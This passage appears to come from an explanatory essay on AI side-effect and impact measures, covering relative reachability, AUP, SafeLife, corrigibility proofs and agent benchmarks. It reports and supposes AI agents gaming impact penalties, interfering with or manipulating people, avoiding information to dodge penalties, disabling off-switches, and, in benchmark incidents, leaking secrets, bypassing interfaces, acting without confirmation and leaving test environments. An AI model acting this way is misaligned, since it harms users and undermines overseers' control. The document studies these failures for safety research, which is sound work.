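Averaging the baseline over both possibilities gives the agent the wrong incentive. With two states, "uneaten" and "gone", and no discounting, the average reachability of "uneaten" in the baseline is 0.9. If the agent does nothing and the person eats the sushi, the reachability of "uneaten" falls to 0. The agent then receives a relative reachability penalty of 0.9/2 = 0.45 for the person's action. It can avoid this penalty by taking the sushi away from the person.

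Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving both runs the same random events, which means fixing the *random seed*, the number from which a simulator generates those events. Their definition of an interference incentive would then apply to each seed separately. If the person comes in under a given seed, the sushi disappears in both runs and the penalty for doing nothing is 0. If the person doesn't come in, an agent that destroys the sushi receives a penalty of 0.5.

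Outside a simulator, there is no seed to fix. Even in a simulator, fixing the seed may not be enough. If the agent's movement uses up one of the random numbers, every later event receives a different number, and the person may no longer come. The programmer can prevent this by giving the person a separate supply of random numbers. But that amounts to assuming that the agent's movements don't affect whether the person comes, and an impact measure is supposed to detect such effects.

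Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of individual histories, which doesn't require a seed. If the agent does nothing, the sushi survives with probability 0.9, as in the baseline, so the difference is zero. The probability rises to 1 if the agent always takes the dish from the person and falls to 0 if it always destroys the dish.

But an agent can match the probabilities while changing what happens in individual cases. Suppose it takes the dish away from every person who comes and destroys it in one ninth of the remaining cases. The sushi still survives in 0.1 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.9 of all runs, so the measured impact is zero, even though nobody who comes gets to eat and the agent destroys the dish in a tenth of all runs. We can detect this by recording whether the person came as well as whether the sushi survived, so how well the comparison works depends on what the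 description includes.

### Small acts with large results

Chaotic systems such as the weather make this worse, because any act can lead to a completely different history. Filan gave the example of a butterfly that flaps its wings and changes all the weather on Earth a year later. This probably shouldn't count as a side effect, but an AI deliberately causing a hurricane that hits an important city should. Both cases change the weather, so the size of the change doesn't distinguish them.

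If a measure counts every such change, the penalty may be too large for any useful action to be worthwhile. Suppose an ordinary route to a goal earns 1 point and a harmful shortcut earns 1.2. Because of chaos, the deviation d is 0.90 for the ordinary route and 0.95 for the shortcut. The agent prefers the ordinary route to doing nothing only if the penalty weight β is below 1/0.90, or about 1.1. It prefers the ordinary route to the shortcut only if β is above 0.2/0.05 = 4, so no value of β meets both conditions.

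Lindner and colleagues describe this dilemma and add that it gets worse as agents get better at predicting the detailed effects of their actions. Making the agent worse at prediction is an unattractive solution because it must foresee side effects to avoid them. They consider chaos less of a problem when it affects only actions the agent rarely needs, such as firing a weapon.

But if an impact measure ignores unpredictable effects, Krakovna said, an agent might deliberately have its impact through them. In the capricious voter example, an AI that could foresee the vote might serve apricots to change the election result. She suggested training agents to act in ways that people can understand, so that serving apricots to someone who wanted biscuits would prompt questions. She didn't know whether this would work, and she thought there was no good definition of a butterfly effect.

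An observer may be able to manage without a definition. If an agent only disturbs the weather at random, hurricanes should hit the city about as often over many runs with the agent as without it. If the agent steers the hurricanes towards the city, they should hit it more often, even if the observer can't tell how the agent does this. Comparing these probabilities could therefore work better for studying agents in a simulator than for restraining them. The method can't do much for a single real election, which nobody can repeat.

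### When other agents respond

People also react to what an agent does, which makes it harder to say who caused a change. In an early post, *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, Turner called an agent *clingy* if it avoids having effects and also stops people from having them. A simple comparison with inaction can make an agent clingy. If a person decides to do something only after seeing the agent act, the comparison counts that decision as part of the agent's impact. The agent can then lower its penalty by leaving people fewer decisions to make.

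Turner tried to separate the AI's effects from those of people's decisions by holding the decisions fixed and comparing what happens with and without each step of the AI's plan. If the AI slides a vase across a table and a person then decides to smash it, the AI isn't penalised for the smashing. The method assumes that the AI can identify every relevant agent and predict their behaviour perfectly.

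The repair also lets the AI avoid the penalty by threatening or manipulating people into causing the effects it wants. Turner could not find a value-free rule for distinguishing forcing someone to break a vase at gunpoint from doing something ordinary after which they happen to break one. One option discussed in a comment under the post is to penalise every departure from the changes that would have happened if the AI had done nothing. That might prevent manipulation, but it "locks us into a particular world-history".

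Shared responsibility would also complicate a descriptive theory. Suppose a robot moves a vase to the edge of a table, and a person bumps into the table and breaks the vase. The vase would have survived if either one had been absent, so each has an impact of 0.5, although the total damage is only 0.5. If two robots hit the vase at the same moment, and either blow alone would have broken it, each has an impact of zero because the vase would still have broken without that robot. In both cases, the individual impacts don't add up to the total change in the room.

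Turner guessed that a better formulation might need something like the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. It adds the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the result on joining. In both vase examples this gives each agent 0.25, which adds up correctly. But it requires knowing what would happen with every possible combination of agents, which means considering many more counterfactual worlds.

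Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, approach the problem from the other side and measure how an agent's actions affect what others can do later. When the agent finishes in state s′, it receives an extra reward of

α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′),

where each V is a possible *value function*, which gives the total reward that some later agent can expect from a state. P(V) is its probability, and α₂ sets how much the agent cares. To discourage harm without rewarding help, they replace V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state.

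In one of their gridworlds, agents take turns to cook in a shared kitchen. One agent leaves traces of peanut, and the next has an allergy. An agent that ignores others leaves the mess, and the next agent can't cook. An agent that considers only its own future use of the kitchen spends one extra step cleaning, which is not enough for someone with an allergy. An agent that considers the next cook spends two steps disinfecting the kitchen. In another test, a tall agent that considers only its own future puts the salt on a high shelf, so a shorter agent needs an extra step.

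This approach can detect the harm done by the robot that locks people in and keeps the only key. Relative reachability is 0.05 when measured from the robot's position, but 0.5 when measured from the position of the people inside.

However, the other agents in these experiments follow fixed policies and act only after the first agent has finished. They can't respond to a threat or change their minds while it is working, so the problem Turner found doesn't arise. The method also needs a source for the probabilities P(V). Caring about others can also lead an agent to interfere. In another test, one agent owned a garden on the shortest path to an exit. When the acting agent gave the owner's interests a weight of 10, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take a longer path.

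In the discussion of Krakovna's post, Turner thought it should be enough to keep an AI from gaining much power, without modelling the power of others. Koen Holtman, another AI safety researcher, replied that people who want to understand power-seeking may need to compare the power of several players, even if the AI's own reward doesn't include that comparison. A theory of how optimisation affects the world may need the same comparison.

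### Comparing weaker and stronger optimisation

Krakovna said she wouldn't be surprised if a better impact measure used a baseline that nobody has thought of yet, but she also said there may be no good answer. Not having a good baseline would be a serious problem for a penalty, which needs one before the agent can start learning. A theory about the effects of optimisation pressure might not need a single correct baseline, because it could compare the same agent under weak and strong pressure.

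Turner made a similar suggestion in a comment on Krakovna's post, which was to train a "dumber" policy and use it in place of inaction at every step, to represent what should normally happen. For a car, this would be a mediocre driver instead of a motionless steering wheel. Turner meant it as a baseline for AUP. The idea that such comparisons could measure the effect of pressure itself is an inference from his suggestion, and neither he nor Krakovna makes it.

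We can see what this would change by returning to the agent that draws n plans and carries out the one with the highest reward. As before, the top tenth of plans by reward break the vase. Suppose that visitors stay away while the agent is there, but without it they would use the room and break the vase half the time. The table compares what happens with the agent to what would happen without it, and to a world in which the vase never breaks.

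| Plans drawn | Probability that the vase breaks | Distance from a world where it never breaks | Distance from a world where it breaks half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.495 |

The agent's impact rises steadily with pressure when measured against an empty room, but falls and then rises when measured against a room with visitors, although the agent behaves in exactly the same way. A law based on distance from a baseline would therefore have to include the baseline. But if we compare the agent with itself at different levels of pressure, going from one plan to ten raises the probability of breakage by 0.55, whatever would have happened without the agent.

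This comparison avoids having to define inaction, but the other difficulties remain. Runs under weak and strong pressure also diverge over time, and other people may react differently to a more capable agent. Somebody still has to choose the weaker version, and random actions aren't a safe default, since a car that steers at random is no safer than one that doesn't steer. The comparison also leaves out any effect that is the same at every level of pressure. If a power plant pollutes equally under a mediocre controller and an excellent one, extra optimisation has not changed the pollution. To find out how much pollution the plant causes, we still have to ask what would have happened if nobody had built it.

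## How far have impact measures been taken beyond gridworlds?

In a gridworld, researchers can run a weaker and a stronger version of the same agent thousands of times and inspect every state it reaches. Outside gridworlds, the first obstacle is computation, because exact relative reachability compares every pair of states and AUP needs each auxiliary goal's attainable utility for every state-action pair.

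Suppose a room contains objects that each have two possible conditions, such as a door that is open or shut. Each extra object doubles the number of states, so it quadruples the number of pairs of states. The table's figures are for five actions and 30 auxiliary goals, the default number of goals in Turner's gridworld experiments.

| Things in the room | States | Pairs of states | Values AUP needs |
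|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.0 million | 154,000 |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 1.1 trillion | 157 million |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 1.2 billion billion | 161 billion |

Turner argues in his thesis that AUP should scale relatively well because it doesn't store a number for every pair of states. With 30 things in the room, it needs about seven million times fewer numbers than a method that does. But AUP's own table still doubles with every extra thing, and 30 is a small number of things for a room. For anything larger, a neural network has to replace the table and estimate attainable utilities in situations it wasn't trained on, so the quality of the penalty depends on those estimates.

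### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0*, the 2019 paper that introduced SafeLife's larger simulated worlds, concluded that relative reachability and AUP both needed more research before anyone could apply them to large environments that change by themselves. Turner and colleagues tried AUP in SafeLife the following year.

SafeLife uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid comes alive, dies or stays as it is, depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent can move, create or destroy a neighbouring cell, or do nothing. The rules don't change cells next to the agent, so it can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it. The 25 × 25 cells the agent sees at a time can form about 10¹⁸⁸ patterns, even if each is only alive or dead, so there are far more states than the billions Turner and colleagues report.

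In three of the four tasks, the agent earned reward for creating grey cells in marked areas, and in the fourth, for removing red cells. The world also contained green patterns, which did not affect the reward. To score side effects, Turner and colleagues compared the green cells at the end of each run with those in a world that had evolved without the agent. The score is 0 if the two arrangements match, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds 4.

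The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each view into a single number, without anyone specifying what the number should represent. That number became the reward for the only auxiliary goal, because giving every possible view a random reward, as in the small gridworlds, would have made the auxiliary goals far too slow to learn. The agent spent the next million steps learning to pursue this goal, and the last 3.9 million on the real task with the AUP penalty.

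The main comparison was with an agent trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, on the task reward alone. Another agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting condition.

| Task | AUP's side effects, compared with PPO | AUP's reward, compared with PPO | Simple penalty, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, lower reward |
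| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, lower reward |
| Create cells, with random yellow growth | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar | Fewer side effects, lower reward |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, but the simple penalty reduced them further in two. Turner and colleagues explain that in every task except the one with yellow growth, green patterns stay still unless the agent disturbs them. Counting changed cells in those tasks is therefore almost the same as counting side effects. In the task with yellow growth, the agent with the simple penalty wandered erratically, while the AUP agent did its task better than PPO and disturbed less than half as many green cells. This is the best evidence that preserving attainable utility helps in an environment that changes by itself.

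Turner and colleagues tuned their settings only on the easiest task and kept them for the others, which makes the other results a fairer test than if they had chosen the best weight for each world. However, they evaluated the agents on the same eight levels used for training. The size of the benefit also depended on the levels. In a separate sweep of settings on the easiest task, the default AUP agent caused just over half of PPO's side effects, compared with 28% in the main experiment. When every episode took place in a new level, some versions of AUP still reduced side effects considerably without losing reward.

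AUP needed about five auxiliary goals in one of the small gridworlds, but in SafeLife one worked well and four or eight worked worse. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying a pattern makes many goals harder to achieve at once, so the damage can be detected with almost any single goal. That would explain why one goal is enough, but not why adding more made the results worse, which they left as an open question.

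SafeLife is much more complex than earlier gridworlds, but it is still a finite grid with a do-nothing action and a simulator that can replay the world without the agent. Turner's thesis nevertheless presents the SafeLife experiments as taking AUP "beyond gridworlds to complex environments". The agent also acts without any penalty for its first 1.1 million steps. A robot taking one action per second would need almost 13 days to take that many steps, and it could do a lot of damage in that time.

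For a theory of how much agents change the world, the choice of score matters as much as the result. AUP restrained the agents here but did not provide a unit of impact. The network learned a different auxiliary goal in each run, and its rewards had no common scale, so Turner and colleagues could not have compared two runs by their AUP penalties. They compared agents using green cells, which had been chosen in advance.

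Their learning curves are more useful for such a theory because they track reward and side effects separately during training. If we treat further training as more optimisation pressure, the curves for the agents with no penalty roughly show how impact changes with pressure. But training also changes how much an agent explores, and Turner and colleagues didn't fit a law to the curves.

Tests in small worlds have continued since. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, who smashed a large vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent has to reach a goal, and a vat stands on the shortest path. With nobody inside, an agent trained on the task alone left 4% of the vats intact, while a penalty calculated from random auxiliary goals raised this to 99.5%. With a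 person trapped inside, the agent without a penalty rescued them 98.7% of the time, but only because the vat was in its way. The penalty reduced the rescue rate to 0.3%.

The penalty prevented the rescue because smashing the vat is a large change compared with doing nothing, whoever is inside. When Tong and colleagues used the same random goals to reward the agent for improving the trapped person's position, the rescue rate rose to 99.8%. The agent needed this separate reward term because low impact alone gave it no reason to help.

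### Setting the weight of the penalty

In SafeLife, the weight λ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1 within a training run, so that the agent could learn the task before the penalty for side effects became large. Turner and colleagues warn that if the weight is too high too early, the agent escapes the penalty by doing nothing. The earlier advice to start with a high weight and lower it between trials has a different purpose, which is to protect the environment while designers look for a useful agent.

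The useful range of final weights was narrow. The agent became more cautious at a final weight of 0.5 and reportedly stopped moving at higher values.

Errors in the estimated attainable utilities could contribute to this. Suppose an action changes nothing, but the estimates for acting and for doing nothing each have an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The absolute difference between them then averages about 0.11, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel. With SafeLife's discount factor of 0.97, an agent that keeps moving accumulates a penalty of about 3.8 times the penalty weight λ, which is 0.38 points at λ = 0.1 and 19 points at λ = 5. An agent that stands still gets no penalty, because it compares an estimate with itself. In practice the two errors are partly shared, so the effect would be smaller, but noise in the estimates always favours inaction.

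The extra computation was comparatively modest, partly because AUP used only one auxiliary goal. A run took about eight hours on a graphics processor with AUP and six with PPO. Training 30 auxiliary goals separately in the same way would take 30 million steps before the agent began its task.

People could also teach an agent the penalty by objecting when it does something harmful. This method doesn't need random goals, and it can protect things that affect hardly any of them, such as the widow's bathwater. Turner points out in his thesis that feedback comes after the mistake, and that the agent must still work out which of its actions people are objecting to. Rare harms are even harder to teach, because if a side effect happens in one run in a thousand, reviewers have to watch about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

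Turner suggests a compromise in which the agent first learns ordinary tasks, such as handling vases, cleaning and making widgets. Designers then use these tasks as auxiliary goals when the agent takes on a more ambitious task. The agent would become cautious about vases and mess without anybody writing a penalty for each. He offers this as speculation, and it would only cover the kinds of things the earlier tasks involved.

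The form of AUP's penalty has also been useful outside research on side effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the comparison between an action and a cautious default but replaces attainable utilities with arbitrary scores.

### When the agent can't see everything

So far the formulas have assumed that the agent knows which state it is in. A household robot doesn't know what is behind a closed door, so it has to work with a *belief*, which assigns a probability to every state it might be in. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts AUP to this case with the penalty

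(1/k) · Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|,

where k is the number of auxiliary functions and each uᵢ scores states between 0 and 1. E_b[uᵢ] is the average score under the agent's present belief b, and E_b′[uᵢ] is the average under the belief b′ that it predicts after its action and the person's reply.

An agent's ignorance can lower this penalty. In a hypothetical example, a button toggles a lamp in the next room. The agent can't see the lamp and thinks it is equally likely to be on or off. The only auxiliary function gives 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. Its average is 0.5 both before and after the agent presses the button, so the penalty is zero, even though the lamp certainly changes. An agent that could see the lamp would get a penalty of 1 for the same act, so an agent that wants to press the button has a reason not to look first.

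The formula also differs from AUP by scoring the state itself instead of what the agent could achieve from it. This is closer to Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to preserve expected utilities. Designers can still include a function that measures whether an option is available, such as Nayebi's example, which gives 1 if the off-switch would work and 0 if it would not.

Nayebi uses the penalty as one part of a proof about *corrigibility*, the property of accepting correction and shutdown. The main theorem concerns a single-round game in which neither the assistant nor the person sees everything. The assistant can act at once and disable its off-switch, wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off. It maximises a weighted sum of five scores, for waiting, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, having low impact and doing the task. If the weights are far enough apart, every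 optimal assistant waits for the person, leaves the switch working, says only true things and incurs no impact penalty. Within those constraints, it does the task as well as possible.

The proof assumes that the task's score has known limits and that doing nothing leaves the world exactly as it was. The second assumption is harmless for one round, but it excludes environments that change on their own, such as those with a moving conveyor belt or a person eating sushi. Over a longer period, it would be equivalent to using the starting state as the baseline, which gave agents a reason to interfere with such changes.

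The weights matter even more. The penalty for any impact that counts must exceed the most the assistant could ever gain from the task. If an auxiliary function measures the eggs, no reward for making an omelette can then justify breaking them. With weights this far apart, the penalty acts as the kind of ban that Krakovna and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Nayebi also allows for errors in what the assistant has learned. In the single-round game, the probability of failure is at most a constant times the error. Suppose the task score lies between −1 and 1, the smallest impact that must count is 0.1, and the designers choose weights of 60, 50, 40, 30 and 1. The constant is then about 1.15, and the error is the planning error plus four times the largest mistake in the learned total. Even with perfect planning, guaranteeing a risk of failure below 5% requires that the learned total never be wrong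 by more than about 0.011, on a scale of roughly 280 points. A learned model can be very accurate on average and still be wrong by much more than that in a few situations.

Another theorem extends the guarantee to many steps and to assistants that create other agents, provided the average squared error meets certain conditions. The proof shows how an impact penalty could fit into a larger design, but designers would still need a way to learn scores accurate enough to meet those conditions.

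### Checking for harmful acts

Agents built on language models work with files, websites and email, where nobody can list all the states. Researchers can study these agents' side effects by looking for particular kinds of harm.

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests agents on 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Some of the tasks include checks for side effects: leaked passwords, damaged documents, a disk left full, background programs left running and several kinds of weakened security. One agent uploaded a project containing a secret key to a code-sharing site. Another noticed that it had about 398 MB of disk space left but still downloaded 372 MB of audio, which left no free space.

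The researchers also went through what two models did in all 108 tasks, whether or not they succeeded.

| Tasks in which the agent... | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Read hidden data inside applications | 16 | 14 |
| Bypassed the visible interface | 27 | 45 |
| Made system-level changes (included in the row above) | 6 | 35 |
| Forcibly closed applications (included in the bypass row) | 11 | 12 |

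These counts record risky acts and don't measure which futures remain attainable. Reading hidden data may change nothing, and a system-level change counts the same whether somebody can undo it in a second or not at all. Some of the side-effect checks come closer to the idea behind AUP. A full disk is a loss of options because it makes any later task that needs to save a file harder, but the check records only that the disk is too full, not how much harder those tasks have become.

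*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classifies 207 reported incidents and exploits involving agents and files. Overwriting or otherwise changing files accounts for 44%, deletion for 39% and leaked secrets for 17%. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. A collection of reports can't establish how often agents cause harm, but it does show what an impact measure would need to detect.

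Relative reachability handles the deletion of a file's only copy well, because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the file exists. Leaked secrets are harder to measure. A leak leaves the files on the computer and the agent's own options unchanged, but it changes what strangers can do. A measure based on the agent's options detects this only if its description of the world includes who knows the secret.

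*Tool declarations* offer a more systematic way to check actions. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office in which every tool has a declaration of whether it only calculates, reads something, makes a correctable change, or makes an irreversible one. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients have read it. The declarations also list the data each tool reads and writes, so a program can replay a record of an agent's actions and check them without human judges. The program checks that a person confirmed every irreversible action, that the agent read the relevant data before changing it, and that it didn't repeat something like a payment.

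On one set of test tasks, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, deleted or sent things without confirmation 94 times. Extra training on good examples raised its success rate from 53% to 99%. Its caution carried over only partly to tools it hadn't seen, because in the basic version it saw the tools' names and descriptions but not their declared effects, and it learned to ask for confirmation based on the names.

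The declarations flag actions based on a designer's judgement about reversibility, but they do not measure how many futures an action has closed off. Kovalenko and Redchych also use replays to find unnecessary actions. They remove one action, run the rest again, and count the action as unnecessary if the final state is the same and no new errors appear. This compares taking an action with doing nothing at that step, and it works because software, unlike a physical environment, can return to an earlier state and run again. If the final states differ, the difference is a natural starting point for measuring the action's impact.

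Designers can also turn such rules into a penalty during training. *RLVP* (2026) describes agents that receive a reward for the outcome and a separate penalty for breaking rules along the way, such as failing to check a condition before acting or repeating a request that somebody has just refused. In simplified administration and customer-service tasks, the penalty brought violations close to zero while success stayed high. In a harder test, it reduced harmful actions about sixfold, but the model hardly ever completed the tasks with or without the penalty, so we can't tell from this test whether a capable agent would remain useful under it. The penalty also applies only to broken rules, so an agent could make many future outcomes unreachable without being penalised.

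### Measuring an agent's influence

Empowerment, the information that an agent's actions carry about future states, is closer to what a theory of impact needs because it requires no list of forbidden acts. To estimate it, Song and colleagues pick a future moment at random, with later moments less likely, and average over the situations the agent meets. They convert the text of observations and actions into lists of numbers, then train neural networks to match each present with its future, both with and without knowing the action. The estimate of empowerment is the average improvement in matching from knowing the action.

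This is influence under the policy the agent actually follows, and it can differ greatly from impact. In the earlier vase example, the agent draws n plans and carries out the one with the highest reward, and the top tenth of plans break the vase. If the future state always reveals whether the agent broke the vase, the agent's choice carries the following amounts of information.

| Plans drawn | Probability of breaking the vase | Expected impact | Empowerment in this sense (bits) |
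|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

With 50 plans, the agent almost always breaks the vase, so observing its action gives us almost no new information. Empowerment is therefore near zero, even though impact is at its highest. The classical definition of empowerment avoids this by using the policy that would give the agent the most influence, which here yields 1 bit at every level of pressure. It measures what the agent could do, but it doesn't change with the agent's behaviour.

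In Song and colleagues' experiments, more capable agents usually had more influence. Removing the instruction to reason before acting reduced estimated empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Letting the agent remember more of its previous steps increased estimated empowerment in both. These experiments vary how well an agent pursues its goals and measure its influence, so they resemble the comparison between weaker and stronger optimisation that a theory would need. However, they do not separate optimisation pressure from general competence at the tasks.

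The relationship between empowerment and task reward was less consistent on real software. Their rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 for three of four kinds of website, but there was no clear relationship for online shopping. With all four kinds combined, the correlation was only 0.39.

Two of the exceptions are informative about impact. On tasks involving a copy of the discussion site Reddit, one model had high empowerment but poor results because in 40% of its runs it left the test environment and visited outside websites, such as the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat this as a failure of the measure, since it didn't predict success, but the high score was a useful warning about side effects. In a customer-service test, small models also scored high because they made many different invalid tool calls and received varied error messages. Those scores were misleading, since the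 models had no more control over anything that mattered.

In another test, Song and colleagues hid a username and password on a website's pages and required the agent to log in before it could do administrative tasks. GPT-4o with a one-step memory managed this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. True values can't be negative, so the second figure shows that the estimates are rough. The method detected a gain in access, the sort of event that AUP's penalty on gains is meant to catch, even though nobody had labelled logging in as important.

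A more direct test of attainable futures for software agents would use the future-task idea. Researchers could save the computer's state after an agent finishes, run other tasks from that state, and compare the results with the same tasks run from a copy the agent never touched. Any drop in success would be a loss of attainable utility, at least for the model doing the later tasks.

The costs reported in OSWorld 2.0 suggest what this would take. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks in its better configuration, at about $34 per attempt. If an agent's side effects halved that rate, by a standard calculation researchers would need about 220 independent attempts from each of the two states, and spend about $15,000 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. They could reuse the attempts from the untouched copy for other agents, and partial scores would probably reduce the number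 needed. A more reliable model would also help, because at an 18% success rate most attempts fail whatever the first agent did.
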